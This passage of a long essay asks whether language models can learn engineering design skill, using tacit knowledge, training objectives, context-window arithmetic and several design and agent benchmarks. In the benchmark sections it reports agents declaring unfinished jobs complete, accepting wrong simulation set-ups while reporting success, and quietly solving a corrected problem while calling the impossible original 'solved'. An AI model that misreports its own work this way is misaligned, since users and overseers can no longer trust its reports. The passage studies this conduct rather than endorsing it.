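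A designer can fall into a milder version of this. If she believes that one supplier's castings are poor, she may order extra inspections of them, and closer inspection finds more flaws in any supplier's castings. Excessive caution is even harder to unlearn. An engineer who makes every wall 2 millimetres too thick will never see one crack, but she will also never learn from experience that a thinner wall would have held. After thirty years, she may sincerely report that her experience has confirmed her rule.

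Simple formulas have often done better than experienced people in such conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between professional judgment and mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to irregular environments, where formulas detect weak cues and apply them consistently.

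In an earlier study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from their scores on a personality test, and fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they were more consistent. Learning from a record of an expert's decisions can therefore produce better judgments than the expert makes, at least when the record already contains the relevant facts. But an engineer facing an ambiguous requirement often has to find those facts first.

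### How much experience text contains

Besides manuals, written documents include accident investigations, product recalls, case histories and arguments on engineering forums about why a bracket cracked. In these texts people act, see the result and revise their beliefs, which is the process the second premise describes. The engineer in the calculation above had 50 housings to learn from, while a model can read about thousands of failures, including slow ones that most designers never hear about. The forum arguments also contain the criticism that Ryle considered essential. A reader of many reports may therefore be better placed than a veteran engineer to judge service life.

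Text can also carry knowledge that its writers never meant to state. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models extracted tacit knowledge from experts' conversations. The extracted knowledge improved later responses more than the experts' own statements of what they knew did. In a second study, it also helped pass knowledge on to novices. This is good evidence against the view that whatever experts cannot articulate is absent from the written record. However, the evidence comes from work done in words, where a transcript captures much of what people do. Minutes of a design meeting capture less, because participants may be pointing at an object, such as a cracked casting.

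This objection also has a philosophical version. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Budding argues language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition requires an internal structure that has meaning and is systematically a cause of what the system does. Davies himself had denied that neural networks meet it. If Budding is right, this removes a general reason for thinking that a model can hold only explicit statements, but it does not show which design knowledge a particular model has.

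Much of the relevant experience never becomes text, and the omissions are not random. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) discuss gravitational wave physicists who explained why they ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up by talking within a closed group of experts, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot, or at present do not, gain access to such talk. Collins (2001) noted that scientists sometimes conceal the tricks of the trade, and that journals lack the space for them anyway. In industry, firms have commercial reasons not to disclose their scrap rates, and few people write a report on a housing whose only fault was excess weight.

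The clearest gap is in local facts, such as how well a particular foundry can cast thin walls or which of a customer's limits are negotiable. Some of these facts are written down, but only inside a company, and Tablan and colleagues observe that organisations own internal knowledge that no model was trained on. Other facts are known only to one person, or will not be known until the next test.

The first premise is therefore most convincing about knowledge of particular places and people, and least convincing about general engineering skill, which has been written about extensively. But like the accountant on her first morning, a newly hired veteran doesn't know the local facts either, so the veteran's advantage would have to be knowing which facts to ask for and remembering the answers.

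### A bank with 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests what happens when everything a worker needs to know about an organisation is in writing. It uses an invented bank with 698 short documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, which were written largely with the help of language models and cover products, fees and internal procedures. In each of 97 tasks, the model under test acts as a customer service agent, and another language model plays the customer. The agent may have to replace a lost card, for example, or dispute a transaction.

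The agent starts with 14 software tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so it has to find and read the right page before it can use one. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends in exactly the right state, so no judge has to assess its answers.

When the models had to search for the documents themselves, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 25.52%. Without the documents, the average was about 2%, all from two tasks that test whether an agent admits that the information is missing. General training thus helped very little with this bank's tasks, as expected from the point about local facts. When Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to search, the best score rose only to 39.69%, by Claude Opus 4.5. That model solved just 26.80% of the tasks in all four attempts.

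The benchmark's design suggests that tacit knowledge does not explain the missing 60%. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each could be completed with only the supplied documents and tools, and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. The bank has no veteran staff or unwritten customs, so the models were not missing unwritten facts about it.

The agents might have lacked know-how in Ryle's sense, like the chess player who knows the maxims but still plays badly. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs, with and without supplied documents, and grouped the explanations. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. About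 5% of failures involved this kind of mistake. In another 4%, agents believed what a customer told them without checking. An experienced clerk might well have avoided both mistakes, but so might a beginner who reread the policy carefully.

Ordinary slips would also produce a low score. If a task takes 9.5 steps and an agent has an independent 91% chance of getting each one right, it will complete about 40% of tasks. Reasoning errors, badly formed tool calls and a lack of practical judgment all leave the database in the wrong state, and the score does not distinguish between them.

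The 39.69% figure is also becoming outdated. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), from June, still uses the original scores for comparison. A month later, Tablan and colleagues used the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as the baseline in a test of their memory system, and it solved 24.8% of the tasks with a keyword search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 16.75% with the same type of search in the original paper. The comparison is rough because the settings differed, and neither score measures how well the newer model would do with the documents supplied.

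Testing human clerks on the same 97 tasks, with the same documents, could help settle what the models lack. If people with years of experience at other banks did much better than equally able newcomers, practice would have taught them something that these documents do not. If the newcomers did just as well, the models' failures would look more like carelessness than inexperience.

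## What training on text and on automatically checked tasks teaches

Whether a model's mistakes look like inexperience or carelessness depends partly on what its training rewarded. According to the argument's third premise, a model learns from training mainly what documents and automatically checkable tasks contain. This list of sources is nearly right, though it leaves out people's ratings of answers. It is harder to say how much design skill a model can get from such sources.

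### What predicting text rewards

Written out in full, the average loss that pretraining lowers is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t out of N, and p is its probability given the tokens before it. The formula contains only what somebody wrote. Whether the design worked does not enter into it.

An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose 80 of every 100 casting guides in the training text recommend a 3-millimetre wall for a certain housing and the other 20 recommend 4, although most 3-millimetre walls crack. Let q be the probability the model gives to "3" at this point in a guide, leaving 1 − q for "4". Its average loss there is

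−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8. A model with q at 0.2 would be a better adviser, but its loss would be 1.33, and training would push it back towards the majority.

Failure reports correct this only partly. If a report describes a 3-millimetre wall and then a crack, a model that expects the crack has a lower loss on that report. Pretraining can therefore teach both what guides recommend and what happened to the housings. But the model learns to produce each in the kind of text where it appeared, so a question that reads like the opening of a casting guide may get the guide's answer. Every token also has equal weight in the loss, so the word that states whether the housing held counts no more than any other in a 2,000-token report.

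### Attempts and scores

In reinforcement learning, the model itself writes the text that the program scores. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give formulas for the two usual forms. Both look for weights that make the average score

E[r(x, y)]

as high as possible, where x is a task, y is the model's response and r is the score. With a verifiable reward, r is 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 if it does not. With human feedback, r comes from a second network, called a reward model, which developers have trained on people's preferences. The usual version of this second form also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference version of itself.

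In each round of Yin and colleagues' experiments, the model attempted 1,024 tasks, and a checker or reward model scored each finished response. Another network estimated the final score at each token. The program made a token more likely if the actual score was higher than the estimate at that point and less likely if it was lower, in proportion to the difference. If the estimate was 0.3, the difference was 0.7 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A cap removed the incentive to change any token's probability by more than 20% in one round.

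The score arrives only at the end, so it does not show which steps contributed to it. If a successful response includes a pointless detour, the program reinforces the detour too. Over many attempts this error averages out, because the detour appears about as often in failures as in successes, while a useful step appears more often in successes. The number of attempts needed is large. Yin and colleagues ran 60 rounds, or about 61,000 attempts at 5,000 competition problems, to raise a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%. A run of this kind took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

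### Why a task must be replayable as well as checkable

The run was that fast because a computer can pose the same mathematics problem as often as needed, at almost no expense. Patel argues that this repeatability matters as much as automatic checking. He calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, in a simulator that starts from the same state each time.

Patel's evidence is the slow progress of models that operate a computer through its screen. Their work is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an item was ordered. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. The developer first has to build a copy of the shop, which still takes a lot of labour. Patel concedes that there are other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. He expects fast progress once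 models can build the copies themselves.

Developers need all this repetition because a model learns so little from each attempt. Patel has his opponents concede that models in training need about a million times as many examples as people do. He gives no calculation for the figure, but the 61,000 attempts are a smaller example of the same inefficiency. Some tasks, such as winning a court case or building a company, cannot be replayed. Patel concludes that a model will have to learn more from each attempt to become good at them.

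Designing a building is another such task. Suppose an architect changes the ventilation layout of an office block to save floor space, and three years later the tenants complain of stale air. The cause may be the new layout, the contractor's ductwork, an unusually hot summer, or a tenant who put twice as many people on each floor as the brief assumed. Nobody can build the same block with the old layout to compare.

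Comparing different buildings would take far more of them than one architect designs. Suppose the better of two layouts satisfies the tenants in 60% of buildings and the worse one in 50%. With n buildings of each kind, the standard error of the observed difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n.

The true difference of 0.1 is twice this error when n is 196, so telling the layouts apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 buildings that are alike in every other respect. An airflow simulator could run 400 versions of a building that differ only in their ducts.

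The architect will never see 400 comparable buildings either, so, like the engineer with 50 housings, she cannot learn from outcomes alone. To learn from one building, she has to investigate. She might visit the block, find no air coming from one of the vents, and trace the fault to a duct that the contractor crushed. One good explanation can teach as much as hundreds of scores, but a training method that receives only a final score cannot use it. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for slow outcomes that people can investigate. It is weaker for outcomes that nobody can explain, because people don't learn much about those from practice either.

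### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

According to Patel, AI companies reply that a model does not have to practise every job. If it trains on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings, it should acquire general skills, such as making progress despite errors and ambiguity, and pick up the rest of a job within a session. Training may be inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel considers it an open question whether the skills generalise that far. Even if they do, he adds, what the model learns in a session is lost unless it gets back into the weights.

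Yin and colleagues tested this reply on a small scale. They gave copies of one model different practice tasks and rewards, but kept the method and the number of tasks the same. After practice on mathematics alone, the model's score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the mathematics problems included almost no programming. Practice on everyday chat requests, with answers scored by a reward model, raised the programming score about as much.

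Training on checkable tasks carried over less well to open-ended conversation. Yin and colleagues measured this skill by how often a language model judge preferred the model's answers to a standard set of answers. The rate was 4.3% before training, 29.9% after practice on mathematics and 61.2% after practice on chat requests scored by a reward model. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%, so more practice of the same kind did not close the gap.

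If larger models behave the same way, practice on checkable tasks will improve a model's stress calculations even if it never practises them. It will do much less to help the model judge what a customer will accept, which it has to learn from people's judgments. The models in the study had between 3 and 8 billion weights and wrote single replies, which is very different from working on a design project for several weeks. Patel suspects that skills transfer poorly from short tasks to long ones. He bases this on Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into it.

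The experiments also offer some support for Ryle's view that people become skilled by practising. When Yin and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 worked solutions, its score on the standard mathematics test fell from 71.6% to 65.8%, though it improved on harder competition problems.

### How models do on design tasks

Early tests of engineering ability focused on documents. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) describes one of them, DesignQA, as a test of whether models understand engineering documents. *EngiBench* (2025) added open-ended problems, such as balancing a drone's range, payload and energy use, and found that models performed far worse than human experts on them.

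In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on EngDesign, a set of 101 engineering design tasks. Software scores each answer by simulating the proposed design. For example, infinitely many controllers can keep a stirred tank at the right temperature while meeting requirements on speed and stability, so no answer key could list them all. OpenAI's o3 did best, meeting every requirement in 34.38% of its attempts. No model passed any attempt at designing an analogue circuit. Guo and colleagues also classified the errors of three models. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints together accounted for 55 to 67% of the errors, and faulty arithmetic for at most 9%.

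EngDesign also provides some evidence on transfer. DeepSeek built its models V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model and gave R1 extensive reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming. R1 passed 25.5% of its attempts at the text-only tasks, and V3 passed 17.9%. R1 also writes much longer reasoning before it answers, and its training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

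All of these were first attempts. When Guo and colleagues gave o3 the simulation results and let it revise its design, it passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. A model that fails once may therefore lack only the feedback that any engineer would have. But the benefit of further rounds shrinks quickly. Each of the 47 tasks in *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gives the model a working design to improve, such as a schedule for charging a battery fast without overheating it or wearing it out. The chance that attempt t improved the design fell roughly as 1/t. At that rate, a model finds about as many improvements between attempts 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Later improvements were also smaller.

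Such work is still difficult for newer models. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 points out of 100. Some tasks were to improve a design within constraints, for example by making a part lighter. On these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 36.4, and 73% of all the models' attempts scored zero. Any design that broke a constraint scored zero. *ConstraintBench* (2026) found the same weakness in planning problems such as crew assignment. The best of its six models satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of cases, but solutions that did so were on average within about 11% of the optimum.

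Poor design judgment explains only part of these scores. On four of Gao and colleagues' tasks, all 28 attempts failed when the model had to pass files between prescribed programs, but 13 of 28 attempts at the same designs succeeded when it could choose its own software. The two strongest models also failed mostly by declaring a job complete when it wasn't. In one such run, the agent had cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong face of the part. This looks more like the bank agents' carelessness than a lack of experience. In *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built simulation models of engineering systems from written specifications. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, scored 42.86, while the reference systems averaged 96.01. About 86% of its simulation models ran, but only 77% had the parts and connections the specification required.

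VEHBench separately tests four stages of designing small vibrating beams that power sensors without a battery, and a different model led at each stage. Models were good at ranking finished designs by a stated policy, which is close to filling in a decision matrix. They were much worse at finding a good design. The best model averaged 39% of the reference power, with designs that broke a constraint counted as zero.

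### A stent in fifteen simulations

The most impressive result comes from *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a real component, a magnesium stent. The stent is a mesh tube that a doctor expands inside an artery with a balloon. The model had to reduce the strain at the bends, where it is highest, without making the expanded stent narrower inside, making it shorten more as it expands, or using more metal. It could change about 1,650 values in the design and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each.

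The model lowered the strain measure by 32%. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, lowered it by about 10% with the same number of simulations. Starostina and colleagues also tested one of the model's earlier designs in a more detailed simulation that the model never saw, and it was still 14% less strained than the original. In another test, they shuffled the results between bends before the model read them. The model then stopped targeting the bends under the most strain, so it had been using the results, not just general knowledge of stents.

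In the pilot sessions, the researchers added variables at the model's request, which Nickel calls expanding the design space. But the limits on width, shortening and metal stayed fixed, and a person wrote the simulation set-up because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success. The 32% figure comes from one run on one stent.

Some slow tasks, such as designing the stent, are also replayable. At two hours per simulation, 61,000 attempts would take 14 years on one processor but about 12 hours on 10,000. A developer with enough processors and software licences could therefore train a model on stent design by trial and error. Adding processors would not shorten the three years before the tenants of an office block complain.

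### Noticing that a requirement is impossible

An engineer also has to notice when no design can meet the specification. In one stage of VEHBench, some briefs were infeasible or lacked necessary information. When the right response was to decline or ask for the missing facts, the 12 models still proposed a design 68% of the time on average.

Some newer models do much better in a simpler test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it impossible, such as a load beyond what the beam could carry. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible versions without any warning that problems might be flawed. The older Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, although it had solved slightly more ordinary problems than GPT-5.5,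 which rejected 28. Skill at calculation therefore does not guarantee that a model will question its instructions.

Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". In several cases it set aside a gauge reading that contradicted the physics. A designer who treated a customer's specification this way would be changing a requirement without asking. In five of the replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so software that read only the structured answer would have missed it.

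The wording of the question also matters. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found that a model may accept an impossible design when asked for a full answer but reject the same design when asked only whether it is feasible. The model evidently could judge feasibility but did not do so when asked for a calculation.

### Tests that keep the requirements fixed

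The designer of the sealed box noticed that no design would work, asked where the 60 watts came from, and had the customer restate the requirement. Hardly any of these tests allow a model to do the same. Guo and colleagues rejected infeasible tasks and had contributors fill in missing or unclear details before a task entered EngDesign. Every EngDesign task has a reference design that meets all the requirements. *Frontier-Eng* likewise includes only tasks with a self-contained specification and a working first design. These rules remove much of the difficulty that Nickel's designers described.

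The rules make sense because a program can score a design only against fixed requirements. No design can meet the sealed box requirements as written, so reviewers would have rejected the task or corrected the 60 watts to 35, making it an exercise in heat transfer.

The third premise applies most strongly here, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks relies on the same kind of task. This training probably gives a model little practice in questioning a specification. It may even discourage the habit, because if every training task has a solution, the model never scores higher by doubting the task. Human raters could reward a well-chosen question, but only if they can tell that it was worth asking.

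*AWARE-US* (2026) comes closer to testing renegotiation. When nothing in a database meets all of a user's conditions, the model has to infer from the conversation which condition matters least to the user and relax that one. Someone looking for a flat who keeps mentioning her dog, for example, would probably give up the balcony before the garden. But the model only has to relax conditions, and none of them is based on a mistake that the user would correct if asked, like the customer's 60 watts.

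Developers could go further by simulating the customer. Shi and colleagues already had a language model play the bank's customers, and a similar model could be given the load records for the sealed box and reveal the average only if the designer asked. The task could then be checked and repeated. But a model that practised this way would learn which limits the simulated customer is willing to drop, and a real company may insist on different ones.

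## Learning within the context window

A model that has practised on simulated customers still has to learn what a real customer will accept, and after release it has to do this without any change to its weights. The quickest way is in-context learning, which is how the engineer's remark about 4-millimetre walls changed the next proposal. In-context learning could support a whole job only if the context window held months of experience and the model could still use it.

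### How earlier text changes a later answer

Most language models are transformers, networks with a stack of layers whose central operation is attention. For each token, every layer calculates three lists of numbers. The query describes what the current token needs, the key describes what kind of information a token offers, and the value is that information. The program compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

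aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

where q · kᵢ is large if the two lists match and d is their length. The layer then computes Σ aᵢvᵢ, an average of the values in which each token counts according to its share.

Suppose the model is about to write the wall thickness of the pump housing. At first the only relevant text is the handbook's figure of 3 millimetres, which gets nearly the whole share. Then the engineer writes that the wall must be 4. If the handbook's figure has a scaled score of 2 and hers has 4, and other tokens are ignored, the shares are

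e²/(e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.12 and e⁴/(e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.88.

The average now consists mostly of her correction, and the later layers turn it into a "4". Each layer of a real model makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, so no single pair of scores determines the answer.

Examples work much like corrections. If the session lists five past housings with their scrap rates, an attention head can find the same point in the earlier entries and retrieve what came next. Pretraining teaches this because writers are consistent. A report that calls a part "the volute" on page 2 will probably do so on page 9, so a model that learns to use the earlier wording predicts page 9 better. The weights therefore hold a general procedure for using earlier text, as well as facts.

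The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new text arrives, so the program calculates them once and stores them in the KV cache, which serves as the model's memory of the session.

### Whether six months on the job would fit

People often say that a new employee is not worth having until about six months into the job. Patel describes the hope that a model could become useful in the same way by keeping all six months of work experience in its context window, without any change to its weights.

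If the job produces 27,000 tokens of text a day, about as much as people speak in two hours of conversation, it produces 3.4 million tokens over 125 working days. That is 1.7 to 3.4 times the size of today's context windows, which hold one to two million tokens and would fit between 37 and 74 of those days.

Memory is a bigger difficulty. Take a large model with 80 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 heads, in lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes

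2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The whole record takes about 1.1 terabytes. On processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each it would fill six, with hardly any room for the model itself. Thousands of users can share one copy of the weights, but each of them needs a separate record.

Newer designs reduce the figure considerably. In older transformers every head had its own keys and values, whereas most large models now let several heads share them, as the calculation above assumes. Engineers can also store each number in one byte with a small loss of precision. Some models let most layers look back only a few thousand tokens, so that only the remaining layers keep the full record. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one short list per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. For the same 80-layer model and the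 same six months, the arithmetic is:

| Design | Memory per token | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 64 heads, each with its own keys and values | 2.6 MB | 8.8 TB |
| 8 shared sets of keys and values | 0.33 MB | 1.1 TB |
| The same, at 1 byte per number | 0.16 MB | 0.55 TB |
| One compressed list of 576 numbers per layer | 0.09 MB | 0.31 TB |
| 8 shared sets, with 20 of 80 layers keeping the full record | 0.08 MB | 0.28 TB |
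| The same, at 1 byte per number | 0.04 MB | 0.14 TB |

The last version would fit on a single processor, but the model would still have to compare each new token with all 3.4 million earlier ones in every layer that keeps the full record. If all 80 layers do, with 64 heads each, this takes about 9 trillion operations per token. Everything else in a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion, so attention would account for nearly all of the computation.

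The estimate also covers only words, but an engineer spends part of her day looking at drawings and cracked castings. Patel notes that video fills the context window far faster than text.

Patel does not think that a growing cache can replace learning in the weights. He argues that a store which grows with every user will not scale, and that people generalise better because they compress what they learn. He likens a model's context to the memory of the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later. The scaling argument is much stronger for pooled experience than for one job. Storing six months of experience at one foundry is expensive but possible, while a million such records would take about 1.1 million terabytes, and no model could attend to them all at once.

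### Why more text can mean worse answers

A record that fits in the window may still be hard to use, and the formula for attention suggests one reason. Suppose that one token matters and its scaled score is 10 higher than that of each of n irrelevant tokens. Its share is

e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n), with e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention, but among 3.4 million it gets 0.6%. To get back to 96%, its lead would have to grow from 10 to about 18. Training mainly on short texts rarely requires a model to separate tokens so sharply. This may partly explain Amodei's remark about models trained on short contexts. The calculation is a simplification, since real models have thousands of attention heads and developers train them specifically for long contexts.

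OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that a fuller context window can slightly impair a model's performance, but it gives no figure for the effect.

Agents can also fail when the material fits easily in the context window. The agents at the invented bank still failed most of the time when the necessary documents were in the prompt, though a typical task gave them only about 5,000 tokens of policy to read.

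### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of how well an agent learns within a session. The agent plays small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, digits or familiar symbols, and their makers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. The agent has to act, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and random play almost never wins a level beyond the first.

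The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions on a level and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap for agents that are much quicker than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games needs some care. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept those that at least two people had finished.

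When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50% (as revised in April). An agent could get that score by clearing only the first level, at human speed, in about 4 of the 55 games used for scoring. The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

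That figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The list does not include the harness used, but it gives GPT-6 99.95%, so its scores for these models are probably comparable to the 99.9%, not the 62.7%.

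Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average about half as many. Patel's estimate that models need a million times as many examples as people concerns training. Within a session, a model can need less experience than people do, at least in games of this size. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

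The games are also much easier to learn than a job. People who finished one typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize points out that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, whereas a foundry can produce a good casting one day and a bad one the next from the same drawing. The agent's notes last only as long as the game, so it could score 100% without retaining anything for the next game.

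### What the model keeps from earlier turns

The same model got very different scores with the two harnesses, which differ in how they handle its history. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models use about one token per cell, so a window of 175,000 tokens holds only about 42 frames. Each harness needs a way to deal with older frames that no longer fit.

OpenAI had examined this problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the software summarises old material. On the public games,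 the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings. It did not report a separate score for each, so the result does not show which mattered more. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But about five weeks later, ARC Prize published scores for Astra under both harnesses, and the difference was larger than the one OpenAI had found. With low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, so the amount of reasoning made little difference on the Provider Adapter.

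Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because without private reasoning the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this.

A shorter record evidently did no harm. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved under both harnesses. Even on the Standard harness, Astra compressed what it saw into its own notation. In one game it summarised thousands of coloured cells in a single line giving the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and what it was carrying (nothing). People compress what they learn, as Patel says, but a model can do some of this in text, without changing its weights.

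For the six-month job, summaries that kept one token in twenty would shrink 3.4 million tokens to about 170,000. That fits easily into today's context windows and takes 55 gigabytes even in the design that would need 1.1 terabytes for the full record. The difficulty is choosing which twentieth to keep. In an eight-minute game, the effects of dropping something important soon appear. At the foundry, a remark in March about damp sand may not matter until castings start to crack in August, and in April there would have been no reason to include it in a summary.

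### Learning during the game or before it

Some of the rise in scores may come from practice on similar games during training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of such practice with the earlier tests in the series. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same doubt about the newer games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after their format became public, and the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Its score of 43.4 on Witness was a statistical tie with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning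 thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his puzzles cannot show what data Anthropic used.

A model that knows a game's rules before its first move did not learn them from the session. A high score on a familiar kind of game therefore overstates how well the model would learn an unfamiliar kind of job. Relying on prior knowledge is not a defect in itself, since experienced engineers also start with a likely solution when they recognise a problem. The results from Witness are for Opus 5 and may not hold for Astra.

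### Whether fixed weights can do the work of years

Even if the window were unlimited and the model made good use of every word, some critics would still deny that it could learn as people do, because they distinguish keeping track of information from building new ways of understanding. A fifteen-year-old with a perfect set of notes is no substitute for the expert she could become after twenty years in a profession. Similarly, no amount of text in the window would turn GPT-2, OpenAI's weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

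Their argument uses a network that starts with random weights and learns to play a video game well as a program adjusts those weights over a million steps. A transformer is trained on records of this progress to predict the network's next move at every stage, and its weights are then frozen. To continue imitating the network as it learns something new, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the network's weights, using only the temporary numbers it computes from its context. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would discover the network's learning procedure, but training a transformer finds only the closest approximation that a transformer with fixed weights can compute.

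The critics conclude that a language model can imitate a person who has not studied a branch of mathematics, or one who has studied it for a month, but could not imitate the years someone spends developing a field that no text describes.

A rough calculation supports the claim that a model cannot literally imitate a network's training within its context window. If the network has a million weights and every step adjusts them all, a million steps make 10¹² adjustments. Even if the model could write down each adjustment in one token, a window of two million tokens would hold only two steps. Letting the model reason at length before it answers would not make up the difference.

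However, a model can learn the same thing as another learner without copying that learner's internal changes. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, because training had already given it ideas to combine, such as objects, walls and turns. A network that starts from random weights may need a million steps for one game. Besides training models to imitate, developers use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model directly for finding things out during a session, although the resulting weights are just as fixed once the model is released.

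In-context learning may still be limited to the hypotheses a model starts with. According to one theory, it approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that fit the evidence. Such a learner can never arrive at a hypothesis outside its set. Suppose a model's hypotheses about why housings crack include only wall thickness and choice of alloy, but the real cause is the humidity on the day of casting. More records will make it more confident in one of the wrong explanations. People have this problem too, but over the years they sometimes acquire new concepts. The main disagreement is over whether a model with fixed weights can do the same.

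Fixed weights can hold an expert's knowledge. Whatever a continually learning system comes to understand, one could copy its weights at that moment and freeze them, and the frozen copy would have the same understanding. Defenders of language models correctly use this argument against the claim that a released model must lack the skill. But the argument doesn't show how a model that lacks the skill could acquire it at work, and the defenders' own suggestions for that mostly involve moving what the model learned in context into its weights.

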